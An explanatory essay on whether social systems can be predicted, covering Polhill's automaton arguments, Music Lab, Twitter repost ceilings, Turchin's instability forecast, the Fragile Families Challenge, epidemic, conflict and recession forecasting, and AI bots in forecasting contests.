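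Even if forty honest attempts to predict society had failed, that would not show that prediction is impossible. The failures could mean that no simulation can predict society, or equally that modellers have so far left out things that matter. Deciding between these explanations requires an argument about the system itself, like Popper's or Moss's, and such arguments apply to some social systems much better than to others. Polhill later argued that complexity alone does not make a system unpredictable. *Is Agent-Based Modelling the Future of Prediction?* (Chattoe-Brown, 2022) goes further and argues that agent-based models have a distinctive contribution to make to prediction in social science.

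A minister who has to choose a policy this month has no reason to trust a forecast from a model that can't predict or from one that nobody has tested, but the difference matters to whoever funds research over the next ten years. Funders could repeat the Swedish contest at every national election, with a proper scoring rule and "no change" as one of the entrants. After thirty or forty elections, they would have enough results for a serious debate about whether the models can predict.

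## The case that social systems are predictable within limits

In 2021 Gary Polhill and his colleagues used two thought experiments to argue that forecasters could, in principle, predict a complex society, one in which many actors respond to one another in loops of cause and effect that nobody controls. They thought prediction was difficult because societies keep producing new kinds of actor, rule and behaviour, not because societies are complex.

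### Four grades of predictability

Polhill's team imagine a forecaster who collects every model that reproduces the known data, runs them all forward and compares the results. Suppose nine models of the fishing port fit its records equally well, and the forecaster wants to know whether the fleet will grow, stay the same or shrink. The table shows how the nine forecasts might divide under each of the team's four grades.

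| Grade | Meaning | Grow | Same | Shrink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariable predictability | All the models give the same result | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Omissive predictability | No model gives at least one of the results | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Asymmetric unpredictability | Every result occurs, some more often | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Symmetric unpredictability | Every result occurs equally often | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Omissive predictability is enough for a boat owner who worries only about a shrinking fleet. Under asymmetric unpredictability, a two-in-three chance of growth would be the forecaster's degree of belief, because only one rule is at work in the port. A forecaster who had started with a different list of models would have reached a different figure.

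### Recovering a lost rule

The team's first experiment uses a cellular automaton, a set of cells that change state step by step according to a fixed rule. In the simplest kind, the cells form a row, each is either 0 or 1, and a cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns (000, 001 and so on). A rule assigns a 0 or a 1 to each pattern, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules.

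The team chose rule 110, under which a cell becomes 1 if it or its right-hand neighbour is 1, unless the cell and both its neighbours are 1. This short rule produces very complicated behaviour. Given the right starting row, it can carry out any calculation that a computer can.

The team also tested whether someone who had forgotten the automaton's rule could recover it from two saved rows. Their program generated two consecutive rows with rule 110, revealed between 1 and 40 cells of the second row, and discarded every rule that did not fit those cells. They ran it 100 times for each number of cells. The program never identified the rule from eight cells or fewer, but it usually did from about 20.

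Each revealed cell shows what the rule does with one pattern. Each new pattern halves the number of candidate rules, from 256 to 128 and eventually to 1, while a repeated pattern leaves the number unchanged. If the patterns turned up at random, 20 cells would include all eight about half the time. Even before all eight have appeared, the remaining rules often give the same value for a particular cell, so the forecaster can predict some cells with certainty without knowing the rule.

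The eight small patterns in a long row of cells come up constantly, even though the whole row may take an enormous time to repeat. As with Popper's caterpillars, the forecaster needs enough similar cases and does not need the whole system to repeat.

Isolation matters as much to prediction as Popper thought. A forecaster who has seen 41 neighbouring cells in a row can calculate only 39 of them one step later, because the cells at each end depend on neighbours the forecaster has not seen. After 20 steps, the forecaster can calculate only one. The limit disappears if the row is a closed ring and the forecaster has seen all of it.

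### Finite but too large to search

If each cell in a grid responds to its own state and those of its eight neighbours, there are 2⁵¹², or about 10¹⁵⁴, possible rules. If every atom in the known universe had tested one rule per shortest physically meaningful unit of time since the Big Bang, they would not have finished. But Polhill's team call a prediction impossible only if no program could ever compute it, as with Turing's problem of deciding whether any given program will stop. Testing every rule is a finite search, so it is not impossible in this sense, however long it takes.

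The rule is easier to find than it looks, because nobody needs to test the possible rules one at a time. A cell and its neighbours can form only 512 patterns, and seeing a pattern once shows what the rule does with it. If all the patterns were equally common, observing a few thousand cells would probably be enough. But the forecaster would have to see every cell and know which neighbours matter, and no forecaster can do that for a society.

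People also act at different times, and a buyer who moves first changes the price that the next buyer sees. In a version of the model where cells act one after another in an unknown order, ten cells can act in 10! = 3,628,800 different orders at each step. Over ten steps, there are (10!)¹⁰, or about 4 × 10⁶⁵, possible sequences.

This number also makes the problem look harder than it is. Ten cells together have only 1,024 possible states. If all orders are equally likely, a forecaster can calculate the chance of each state after one step, use those chances to calculate the next step, and so on. That takes about 4 billion calculations, which an ordinary computer can easily do. A few hundred cells would have far too many states to list, but the forecaster could try a random sample of orders, as weather forecasters try a sample of starting values. A forecaster who doesn't know the order can't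 make an exact forecast but can still estimate probabilities.

The second experiment replaces the cells with agents that each run their own program, have a hidden memory and write to a shared tape. The forecaster sees only the tape. The search is still finite if the forecaster knows how many agents there are and how many states each can be in, which the team admit is a luxury. They expect omissive predictability at best, meaning the forecaster could rule out some futures but not pick out the one that will happen.

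### When the system produces something new

Endogenous novelty changes this conclusion. Suppose that one of the eight patterns in the simple automaton is so rare that nobody has seen it, and that it turns a cell to a new state, 2. With three states there are 27 patterns, of which the forecaster has seen seven. Each of the other 20 could lead to any of the three states, so 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, rules fit the record equally well. The forecaster has no evidence about how a row with 2s behaves, even though the rule has not changed and nothing has come in from outside.

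Polhill's team compare this to looking for smartphones in the works of Shakespeare. They conclude that present data become less informative the further ahead a forecaster looks, and that trying to predict a society that keeps producing novelty is futile beyond the short term. Popper had reached a similar conclusion by arguing that nobody can foresee future knowledge, but the automaton shows that the problem can arise even where nobody discovers anything.

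The team's result is strongest where novelty has replaced everything in the old system, as they assume when they call the outcome symmetrically unpredictable. Real societies seldom change so completely. Smartphones transformed how people shop and meet, but children still started school at much the same age. The length of the "short term" therefore depends on what someone wants to forecast.

A model of the present system can also help people notice when the system changes. Under the old rule, the fishing port would have 68 boats after one year. If an official counts 74, the gap is a sign that something new has happened, such as the owners' cooperative, although the official can't tell from the number what it was.

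### Music Lab

When outcomes are only partly predictable, forecasters need to know how accurate a prediction could be. Hofman and colleagues made estimating this limit one of three tasks for social science. They described two imaginary extremes, a "skill world" where success depends almost entirely on qualities that could in principle be measured, and a "luck world" where it depends almost entirely on chance. If a model performs far below the limit, researchers have a reason to look for better data or a missing cause, but they can work on something else if it is already close.

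Suppose half the posts on a social network are good and half are poor. Good posts get either 10 or 30 reposts and poor ones either 0 or 20, with equal chances. A forecaster who knows which posts are good will forecast 20 for those and 10 for the others. Every forecast misses by 10, so the average squared error is 100. A forecaster who can't tell them apart will forecast 15 every time and have an average squared error of 125. Knowing the quality therefore removes a fifth of the average squared error, and if the rest is pure luck, nobody can remove more. Statisticians call this fraction R², or the share of variance explained.

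The idea goes back to an experiment often called Music Lab, which Salganik, Dodds and Watts described in 2006 in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. They offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 people, mostly visitors to a website for teenagers. Participants could listen to, rate and download the songs. Some saw only the names of the bands and songs, while the others also saw how many earlier participants had downloaded each song.

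The researchers randomly divided this second group into eight "worlds" with separate download counts, all starting at zero. This let them watch the same market develop eight times, which no historian can do with a country. They measured each song's quality by the choices of the people who saw no counts.

Better songs did better on average. But success was more unequal in all eight worlds than in the group that saw no download counts, and a song's share of downloads varied more between worlds than between random halves of that group. The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but little else about a song's success was predictable. Watts later cited "Lockdown" by the band 52metro, which ranked 26th in quality but came first in one world and 40th in another.

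The team also varied the strength of the influence, scattering the songs over a grid in the first version and listing them in order of downloads in the second. The songs' success was more unequal and less predictable in the second version. Even a record company that knew the quality of every song exactly would have failed to predict the hits.

Salganik and colleagues expected advertising and reviews to make social influence stronger in real markets than in their experiment, though a record company that controls the advertising can also use it to make its forecast come true. They got similar results when they repeated the experiment with a quite different group of people. In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), they inverted the popularity ranking shown to some of their 12,207 participants. Most songs then moved towards their false rank, but the market as a whole did not settle into the inverted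 order.

### The reach of a Twitter post

Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, looked for an upper limit on predictive accuracy in a case with far more data. They analysed 852 million Twitter posts by 51 million users and tried to forecast how often other users would repost each one. They fitted their models to the first three weeks of February 2015 and tested them on the last week.

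| Information given to the model | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| The post's content and how well its link had done before | Well under 5% |
| Basic facts about the user, such as number of followers | Nearly 20% |
| The same, plus the reach of the user's earlier posts | 42% |
| The same, for posts with complete data only | Up to 48% |

The best earlier model had explained about 34 per cent of the variance. But the reach of a user's earlier posts alone predicted almost as well as all the information combined. Martin and colleagues took this as a sign that much of the remaining variance was luck, though they accepted that someone might find a better model.

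They then simulated a network of 7 million users, about which they could know everything, in which posts spread like an infection. They ran each combination of starting user and infectiousness 1,000 times, about 8 billion runs in all, and measured how much the results varied by chance alone. If every post was equally infectious and the forecaster knew exactly how infectious, the ceiling was 93 per cent. If infectiousness varied by only 15 per cent from post to post, the ceiling fell to 60 per cent, even though the forecaster still knew each post's exact value. Imperfect knowledge also lowered the ceiling, in one setting from 80 per cent to below 60 when the typical error in the forecaster's estimate rose from 20 to 30 per cent.

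These ceilings apply to the simulated network, and the real network's ceiling may be different. They also depend on how accuracy is measured. Fewer than 3 per cent of posts were reposted ten times or more, and squared error gives great weight to the few that spread very widely. A model could explain less than half the variance and still be good at picking a hundred posts that will mostly do well.

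### Later work on ceilings

Much of the later work on reposts addresses the easier task of early detection. *AutoCas* (2025), for example, uses language models to forecast how far a post will spread, or how many citations a paper will collect, from its early reposts or citations. Better results on that task don't show that Martin and colleagues set their limit on predictability too low, because they used only information from before each post.

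The study of upper limits on predictability has also become a research field, which Xu, Bi and colleagues (2025) review in *Predictability of Complex Systems*. The field's best-known result comes from the mobile phone study in which people were at their most-visited location 70 per cent of the time. The researchers estimated that an ideal method could locate people correctly about 93 per cent of the time.

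They calculated this from entropy, a measure of uncertainty in which one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If a person's past movements leave *S* bits of uncertainty about which of *N* places they will be in next, the highest possible accuracy Π satisfies

*S* = −Π log₂ Π − (1 − Π) log₂(1 − Π) + (1 − Π) log₂(*N* − 1).

For someone who moves between two places, the last term is zero. If 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, Π is 0.9, so no method that uses only the person's past movements can be right more than 90 per cent of the time.

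Simple models can come close to the theoretical limit on predicting people's movements. In a study of 500,000 phone users in Côte d'Ivoire, a model that used only a person's present location reached about 93 per cent of that limit, and models that also used earlier locations did little better. Even after the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, when people travelled further, the limit on predicting their movements stayed at about 80 per cent. Many of them went to places where they had spent Christmas and New Year.

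However, Xu and colleagues report that the 93 per cent figure falls markedly when researchers record locations more precisely. It is easier to forecast which district someone will be in than which shop.

*Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction* (2026) makes the more general point that where the ceiling on predictability is low, even the best possible forecast improves only slightly on the baseline, and a more elaborate model can't help. The ceiling depends on what the forecaster knows, so new information can raise it. For example, people's movements are easier to predict if the forecaster also knows where their friends go. Researchers who find a low ceiling therefore have reason to stop refining the model, but not necessarily to stop looking for data.

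Hofman, Watts and others extended their programme in a 2021 paper in *Nature*. According to the University of Pennsylvania, they asked researchers to alternate between explaining and predicting, test models outside the setting they were built for, and register predictions in advance.

### Turchin's forecast

Researchers can collect data on millions of phone users and Twitter posts in a month, but historians have few revolutions to study. Peter Turchin, who tests mathematical theories of history on past societies, nevertheless forecast in a 2010 letter to *Nature* that western Europe and the United States would probably see "growing instability" over the following ten years.

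The forecast came from structural-demographic theory, which the sociologist Jack Goldstone developed to explain revolutions. Turchin and Korotayev (2020), in *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade*, compare revolutions to earthquakes. Pressure builds up slowly and somebody can measure it, but the event that finally sets off the upheaval may be impossible to foresee. Their Political Stress Indicator multiplies three kinds of pressure:

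- **Popular hardship:** the inverse of the relative wage (wages divided by GDP per head), times the share of people who live in cities, times the share aged 20 to 29.
- **Competition within the elite:** the inverse of relative elite income, times the number of elite members per government job.
- **Weakness of the state:** national debt as a share of GDP, times the share of people who distrust the government.

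Multiplying the pressures makes them reinforce one another. If each rises by a fifth, the indicator rises by 73 per cent. But it also means that a state with no debt scores zero, however poor and angry its people are. The United States paid off its national debt in January 1835, a year notorious for its riots.

Turchin and Korotayev checked the forecast against a database of anti-government demonstrations and riots involving about 100 or more people. In the United States, the yearly number of both rose about tenfold after 2010, and peaceful demonstrations were five times as common as riots. The pattern was the same in Britain, and unrest also rose in France, Italy and Spain. They concluded that the forecast was accurate.

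The forecast deserves some credit because unrest had been declining for decades, and anyone who treated that trend as a law, the mistake Popper warned against, would have forecast continued calm. Turchin instead looked at the conditions behind the trend. The data end in 2018, but the authors expected turbulence to last for years. The attack on the US Capitol in January 2021 and the very large protests of 2025 fit that expectation.

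The evidence for the theory itself is weaker. The 2010 forecast didn't specify how to measure instability or how much it had to grow, and when unrest is very low, a small increase is enough to fulfil it. Unrest also rose at nearly the same time in all five countries, although their earlier peaks had come at different times. This could point to a shared cause, such as the 2008 financial crisis or the spread of smartphones, rather than to slow pressures in each country. Someone who expected trouble after a financial crisis would have made the same forecast in 2010.

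Cliodynamics is Turchin's name for the mathematical study of history. Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos (2026), in *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, point out that one accurate forecast can't validate a whole research programme. Of the 35 works they found on structural-demographic theory, 16 apply it to particular cases and only two set out to test it, one of which is Turchin and Korotayev's own assessment.

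They also describe a failure caused by poor data. In 2019 a team using Seshat, a large database of past societies that Turchin helped to build, reported in *Nature* that complex societies came before moralising gods. The team retracted the paper in 2021, after critics showed that most of the relevant entries were missing and that the team had treated the missing entries as evidence that people did not believe in such gods. Without that step, the result reversed.

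Some historians object that a few variables can't capture the chance events that decide history. Turchin replies that populations can be predictable even when individuals are not, just as the chaotic motion of molecules produces regular laws of heat. This is a good argument where individual differences cancel out, as they roughly do in birth and death rates. But in the Music Lab experiment, small early differences grew despite thousands of participants, because people could see one another's song choices. Turchin therefore has to show that individual differences cancel out in the pressures his theory describes.

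### Whether concepts are the obstacle

In Daily Philosophy's *Asimov's Psychohistory*, the philosopher Catherine Greene considers Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels who uses mathematics to predict the fall of a galactic empire. Greene thinks that better computers and theories might overcome complexity, and that forecasters might even learn to allow for people who react to forecasts. She sees more trouble in the concepts people use to describe society.

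Social terms such as "poverty" and "revolution" can't be defined as exactly as gold, which a chemist can define by its atoms. Each term covers a cluster of features, none of which is always necessary, so people can agree about the facts and still disagree about whether the word applies. Greene gives the example of a forecast that poverty will disappear within 100 years. By then everybody might have enough food and good housing, but some people might lack a technology needed to use a bank. She recommends forecasting things that are easy to measure, such as population.

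Turchin's forecast supports her, since "instability" had no agreed measure until he and Korotayev chose one ten years later. Official statistics depend on definitions too. In 2025 the World Bank raised its line for extreme poverty from $2.15 to $3 a day, and its estimate of how many people were extremely poor in 2022 rose from about 713 million to about 838 million. A forecast of fewer than 750 million would have been right under the old estimate and wrong under the new one.

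Forecasters can solve much of this problem by fixing the definition and the data source in advance. But they then forecast something narrower than poverty, and new forms of hardship may make the old poverty line less relevant. Greene's objection overlaps with Polhill's here, because a concept can become outdated when society produces something that the people who defined it never considered.

But clear concepts are not enough for accurate prediction. Downloads and reposts are easy to count, yet Music Lab and the Twitter study still found large errors that better definitions would not remove. Greene gives the percentage of humans living on Mars as an example of an easily measured quantity. Anyone could check a forecast of that percentage for 2100, but making a good one would require knowing what engineers will invent and what governments will pay for.

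## How accurate social forecasts have been

School grades, births and deaths in war are easy to count, and researchers have measured the accuracy of forecasts of all three. Forecasters of individual lives can learn from thousands of similar cases, but there are few past wars and recessions to learn from, and the next one may have new causes.

### Individual lives

In 2017 hundreds of researchers took part in the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest to predict how a group of American 15-year-olds and their families were faring (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020, *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*). The contest used a study of children born in large American cities around 2000. Interviewers had spoken to the families at the birth and when the child was 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15, but the data for age 15 were not yet public, so the organisers could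 test contestants on facts that none of them could look up, as Edmonds recommends.

Contestants received 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, covering the child's birth to age 9. For half the families they also received six outcomes from when the child was 15, and they had to predict the same outcomes for the other half. Two outcomes concerned the child (school grades and perseverance), two the household (eviction and material hardship), and two the main carer (losing a job and taking part in job training). Valid entries came from 160 teams, many of which used machine learning.

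The best entries explained about 20 per cent of the variance in grades and in hardship, and about 5 per cent in the other four outcomes. Even explaining 20 per cent of the variance reduces the typical error by only about a tenth. If predicting the average grade for every child gives a typical error of 0.70 of a grade point, for example, the error falls to 0.70 × √0.8, or 0.63.

The baseline was a simple regression on four variables chosen by an expert: the mother's race, education and marital status at the birth, and an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it. The best entries did slightly better than this, and many did worse. The entries' predictions differed less from one another than the best of them differed from the truth. All the teams tended to predict badly for the same children, mostly those with unusually high or low grades, so a more sophisticated method would probably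 not have helped much.

Social scientists had already published more than 750 articles based on these data. Salganik and colleagues suggest three ways to reconcile that with the poor predictions. Researchers may understand children's lives less well than they thought, prediction may be a bad measure of understanding, or their understanding may be correct but lack a theory of why lives are hard to predict.

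Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, looked for such a theory by interviewing 40 of the families, choosing many whose children had done much better or worse than the best model predicted. They divide forecast error into irreducible error and learning error. Suppose two children have identical records up to age 9, but one later averages a grade of 2 and the other a grade of 4. The best possible forecast for both is 3, which gives an average squared error of 1. This error is irreducible because no method can remove it without more information. A forecast of 2.5 for both gives an average squared error of 1.25, and the extra 0.25 is learning error.

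Some of the irreducible error came from events after the age-9 interview, when the children's records in the contest ended. A girl called Bella had a happy, stable childhood, but then her father died, her mother became depressed, and Bella eventually dropped out of school. A boy called Charles attended an online school, and in the term whose grades were being predicted he worked in the basement, where he often played video games. The model predicted a grade average of 3.15, but he got 1.75. His mother then banned him from the basement, and his grades recovered.

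Other errors came from what the survey had missed or measured roughly. Lola, whose mother was involved in illegal activities, got to school because an elderly neighbour got her ready every morning, and the survey had no question about such neighbours. Asking more questions would reduce this kind of error but increase learning error. With 12,942 yes-or-no variables there are 2¹²⁹⁴² possible combinations of answers, far more than the number of people who have ever lived, so the forecaster has no exact match for a child to learn from.

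The six outcomes in the Challenge might have been unusually hard to predict. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Outcomes* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) tested this by using data from the same study to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, with up to 15,160 models trained for each. The median share of variance explained was 3 per cent. For 31 per cent of the outcomes, the chosen model was no better than guessing the average. The median gain over a regression on a single variable was one percentage point.

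Outcomes that change slowly were the most predictable. Models explained 63 per cent of the variance in whether the child's parents were married to each other, 62 per cent for the child's height and 53 per cent for household income. Even here, the complicated methods added little. The child's sex and height at age 9 predicted later height as well as the best model did. Outcomes about parents were easier to predict than outcomes about teenagers, and scales that averaged several answers were easier to predict than single answers. Cantrell and colleagues have used only half the families so far and are keeping the other half for a final test.

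*Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports a Dutch contest that tested whether a larger data set would make forecasts more accurate. Its 147 participants used information up to 2020 to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child in the next three years. Most used a survey with outcomes for 1,382 people, and a smaller group also used government registers covering nearly six million.

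The organisers scored entries with a measure called F1, which combines precision (the share of people predicted to have a child who did) and recall (the share of people who had a child whom the model found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best survey model | 91% | 66% | 0.76 |
| Best register model | 55% | 64% | 0.59 |
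| Survey: only whether and when people intend to have a child | | | 0.64 |
| Survey: age, sex, partner, children and education | | | 0.25 |

The survey scores are slightly inflated because a larger share of people in the survey sample had a child. After the organisers corrected for this, the best survey model did no worse than the best register model. A language model trained on people's life histories did no better than older methods, and a model trained on 100,000 people was almost as good as one trained on millions. The survey had the advantage of asking people whether they wanted a child, and only 38 per cent of the survey entries beat a model that used this question alone. Election pollsters also have the advantage of asking people about their intentions.

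Sivak and colleagues also estimated the highest score any model could have reached. They simulated a population in which everyone who has a partner and wants a child starts trying immediately, and only conception, miscarriage and contraceptive failure are left to chance. A model given everyone's intentions reached an F1 between 0.86 and 0.94 for the survey sample, depending on how many births follow contraceptive failure. The best entry scored well below this. The true ceiling is probably lower than the simulation suggests, because it leaves out the effects of chance on people's jobs and relationships.

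### Epidemics

Influenza returns every winter, so forecasters have a pattern to learn, but their forecasts can still be overconfident in an unusual season. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention runs a contest called FluSight and combines the entries into one forecast, known as an ensemble. According to *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (2026), the ensemble's 90 per cent ranges contained the true figure 86 per cent of the time in 2023–24 but only 76 per cent in the more severe 2024–25 season.

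New Zealand's influenza forecasts in 2025 gave ranges that were too wide. *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026) reports that, in forecasts up to 28 days ahead, 99.6 per cent of influenza figures fell within ranges meant to contain 95 per cent. The early forecasts for Covid-19 were slow to pick up its rise.

Covid-19 was a harder test because it was new. From April 2020 the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly forecasts from dozens of teams before the outcomes were known. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) compared 28 models of weekly deaths over 79 weeks, including a baseline that projected last week's number of deaths forward. The score penalised both wide ranges and missing the true figure. The Hub's ensemble had 39 per cent less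 error than the baseline, and its 95 per cent ranges contained the true figure 90 per cent of the time. Nine of the other models were no better than the baseline.

Forecast errors grew with the horizon and were about 76 per cent higher at four weeks than at one. Two teams forecast all 50 states 20 weeks ahead, with errors 2.9 to 4 times their one-week errors. Even so, the models became more useful relative to the baseline as the horizon grew from one week to four.

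| Weeks ahead | Baseline's average error | Lowest average error of any model | Models that beat the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.8 | 24.9 | 11 |
| 4 | 70.1 | 39.9 | 19 |

A forecast of "no change" is good for next week but poor for next month. A forecaster can therefore be less accurate a month ahead than a week ahead and still give a hospital more new information.

The models did worst when the epidemic changed direction. They forecast too few deaths when deaths were rising and too many when deaths were falling. In some of these waves, the ensemble's 95 per cent ranges included the actual number of deaths less than 80 per cent of the time.

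Forecasts of Covid-19 cases were much worse than forecasts of deaths. Most people who will die of the disease in the next two weeks have already caught it, so forecasters can use case figures to predict deaths. They have less warning of changes in cases. Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, found that of about 22 teams, only seven beat the no-change baseline for states and 11 for the whole country. Most teams did better against the baseline in larger areas than in smaller ones. In the growth phases of three waves, fewer than half the true figures fell within the forecasts' 95 per cent ranges. The CDC stopped publishing case forecasts in December 2021, as the Omicron variant was spreading. In the last set it published, the true figures for most places fell outside every forecast range.

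### Armed conflict

Wars are rarer than epidemics, and most places have none in any given month. The Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), a project based in Sweden and Norway, forecasts deaths in armed conflict and has held two prediction contests. The first asked for forecasts of how the number of deaths would change in African countries, and in small areas within them, from October 2020 to March 2021. Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2024) report in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* that most of the models did worse on common measures than a forecast of no change, and that even the most sophisticated models tended to miss outbreaks in peaceful places. The war in Tigray, in northern Ethiopia, began during those six months and killed more than 1,300 people in one month.

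The common measures are part of the problem, because a forecaster can score well by always predicting peace. If 0.4 per cent of areas see a conflict death in a given month, a forecaster who gives every area a zero chance gets a Brier score of 0.004, close to the perfect score of 0, without identifying any of the areas at risk. Forecasts of the average number of deaths can hide differences in risk. A 60 per cent chance of 2 deaths and a 1 per cent chance of 120 deaths both average 1.2, but an aid agency would prepare for them very differently.

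Hegre and colleagues therefore asked entrants in the second contest for the probability of each possible death toll. Thirteen teams submitted 24 sets of forecasts for July 2024 to June 2025, using data up to April 2024. They also forecast each year from 2018 to 2023 as if it were still to come.

*Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues, 2025) describes one team's entry, which covered 13,110 squares of land, each about 55 kilometres wide, in Africa and the Middle East. In tests on past years, its forecasts up to a year ahead consistently beat simple ones based on each area's history of conflict. The margins were tiny, which is unavoidable when almost every square is peaceful, but the team found in a simulation that such margins can reflect a real improvement. By Edmonds's standard, these tests are weaker than a live forecast because the years were already over.

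Past violence is usually the best guide to future violence. In *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025), a model that used only past patterns of conflict, with no political or economic data, ranked places by risk better than VIEWS's 2020 model and beat a no-change forecast on most measures. Mittermaier and colleagues say that current systems are much better at predicting where conflict is likely than when it will begin. Earthquake forecasts have the same limitation. Researchers disagree about how far ahead conflict can be forecast. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) forecasts six months ahead, on the grounds that twelve probably exceeds what its kind of method can reliably predict.

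### The economy

In 2018 Zidong An, João Tovar Jalles and Prakash Loungani studied 153 recessions in 63 countries between 1992 and 2014. The average private forecast made in April of the preceding year predicted only five of them. Forecasters usually expected a recession year to be worse than normal, but they underestimated how bad it would be until the year was nearly over. Official forecasts were almost identical to private ones.

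These countries had a recession in roughly one year in ten, so an economist who always forecast growth would have been right about 90 per cent of the time. Economists have therefore risked little by making the same forecast as their colleagues. When they did predict a recession, they have sometimes been just as wrong. In October 2022 economists surveyed by the Wall Street Journal put the chance of an American recession within a year at 63 per cent on average, and a Bloomberg model estimated it at 100 per cent. No recession came, and the economy grew by more than 2 per cent in 2023, so the Bloomberg forecast has a Brier score of 1, the worst possible.

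Inflation forecasters also failed at a turning point. In December 2020 the typical forecast among policymakers at the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, was 1.8 per cent inflation in 2021. A year later they expected 2.6 per cent for 2022. Inflation was between 5.5 and 6 per cent in both years. A forecast of no change would have been even further off for 2021, but within a percentage point for 2022. The policymakers also expected to raise interest rates far less than they did, which makes the second error look worse, since higher rates should have reduced inflation.

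In November 2021 the Bank of England expected British inflation to peak at about 5 per cent in April 2022, but it reached 11.1 per cent in October 2022. Part of the error came from outside the economy, because Russia's invasion of Ukraine raised energy prices, but inflation had already passed 5 per cent before the invasion. In 2024 Ben Bernanke, a former head of the Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank's forecasts and found that they had become much less accurate, but that other central banks had made similar errors. Forecasters who use the same data and the same models of a stable economy are likely to make similar errors when the economy changes.

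### Forecasting contests

In the 1980s Philip Tetlock began collecting forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics, and he published the results in 2005. On average the experts barely beat random guessing and were less accurate than simple rules that extended recent trends. Their accuracy fell towards chance for events three to five years ahead.

Tetlock then helped to run the Good Judgment Project, which entered a tournament sponsored by the American intelligence agencies between 2011 and 2015. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for events such as elections and treaty signings, mostly less than a year ahead, and revised them as news came in. The project called the best 2 per cent "superforecasters". They were more accurate 300 days before an event than ordinary volunteers were 100 days before it, and most of them stayed near the top in later years, so luck alone does not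 explain their accuracy. The results are good evidence that people can forecast political events months ahead. They also make the poor record of the experts in Tetlock's earlier study weaker evidence that politics is unpredictable.

AI systems now compete in such contests. Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events, has regularly compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI programs, or bots. Wilson and Bash (2025), in *Q2 AI Benchmark Results*, found the professionals clearly ahead in the second quarter of 2025. In the spring of 2026, Metaculus scored 173 bots, 62 of them its own, on 297 questions, and the professionals' lead was very small. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) reports a statistical tie on questions from May to August 2026. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, compared with 20 points in the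 spring of 2025.

These points are 100 times the difference between the logarithms of the probabilities the two sides gave to the actual outcome. A 20-point lead means that the professionals typically gave that outcome about 1.22 times the probability the bots gave it. With a 0.26-point lead, the ratio is 1.003.

The change was just as quick in the Metaculus Cup, which anyone can enter. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a simple bot run by Metaculus came 37th of 551 in the summer of 2025 and 33rd of 1,130 in the spring of 2026. The news agency AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026) that AI systems took the first two places in September 2026.

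Other comparisons support the same conclusion less directly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) compares AI systems with superforecasters whose predictions the institute last collected in 2024, so it has to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. ForecastBench also includes questions taken from betting markets, for which forecasters see the current price. According to *The copier line*, 442 of 527 forecasters scored worse on these questions than the price they had seen, and none demonstrably beat it.

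AI systems have therefore caught up with the best people at short-range forecasting, and they are cheap enough to run on far more questions. Whether they can improve much further depends on how much of the remaining error is due to chance. In the Fragile Families Challenge and the Dutch contest, very different methods were about equally accurate. Most bots in forecasting contests also use much the same news as the people they compete with.

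### The results of experiments

An experiment tests a conditional prediction directly. A researcher divides people at random into two groups, shows one group a message about, say, vaccination, and compares the groups' answers afterwards. A forecaster can predict the difference between those answers. Anything else that happens that week affects both groups alike, so random assignment largely makes up for the fact that the groups aren't isolated from outside events.

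In 2024 Luke Hewitt and colleagues used GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, to predict the results of 70 survey experiments with about 105,000 American participants. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the 476 measured effects (1 would be a perfect linear relationship). The correlation was no lower for experiments that had not been published when the model was trained, so it can't be due simply to memorized results.

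Forecasts can correlate highly with the true effects and still get their sizes wrong, as GPT-4's did by predicting effects that were too large. If the true effects of three messages are 1, 2 and 3 points and a forecaster predicts 3, 6 and 9, the correlation is perfect, but the average squared error is four times that of a forecaster who predicts no effect for any message. A correct ranking is enough for choosing between messages, but a government deciding whether a campaign is worth its cost needs to know how large the effect is.

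Predictions are also less accurate for what people do over several weeks than for what they answer a minute later. In 2021 Katherine Milkman and colleagues reported an experiment on 61,293 members of an American gym chain, who were given one of 54 four-week programmes to encourage exercise or placed in a comparison group. Outside judges failed to predict which programmes would work best. When Hewitt's team tried GPT-4 on very large experiments like this one, the correlation fell to 0.37.

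Combining forecasts improves accuracy here, as it did with Covid-19. In a 2018 study, Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope asked 208 academics to forecast how 15 incentives would affect people's effort at a dull typing task. The average forecast was more accurate than 96 per cent of the individual ones. More senior or more widely cited academics did no better than the others.

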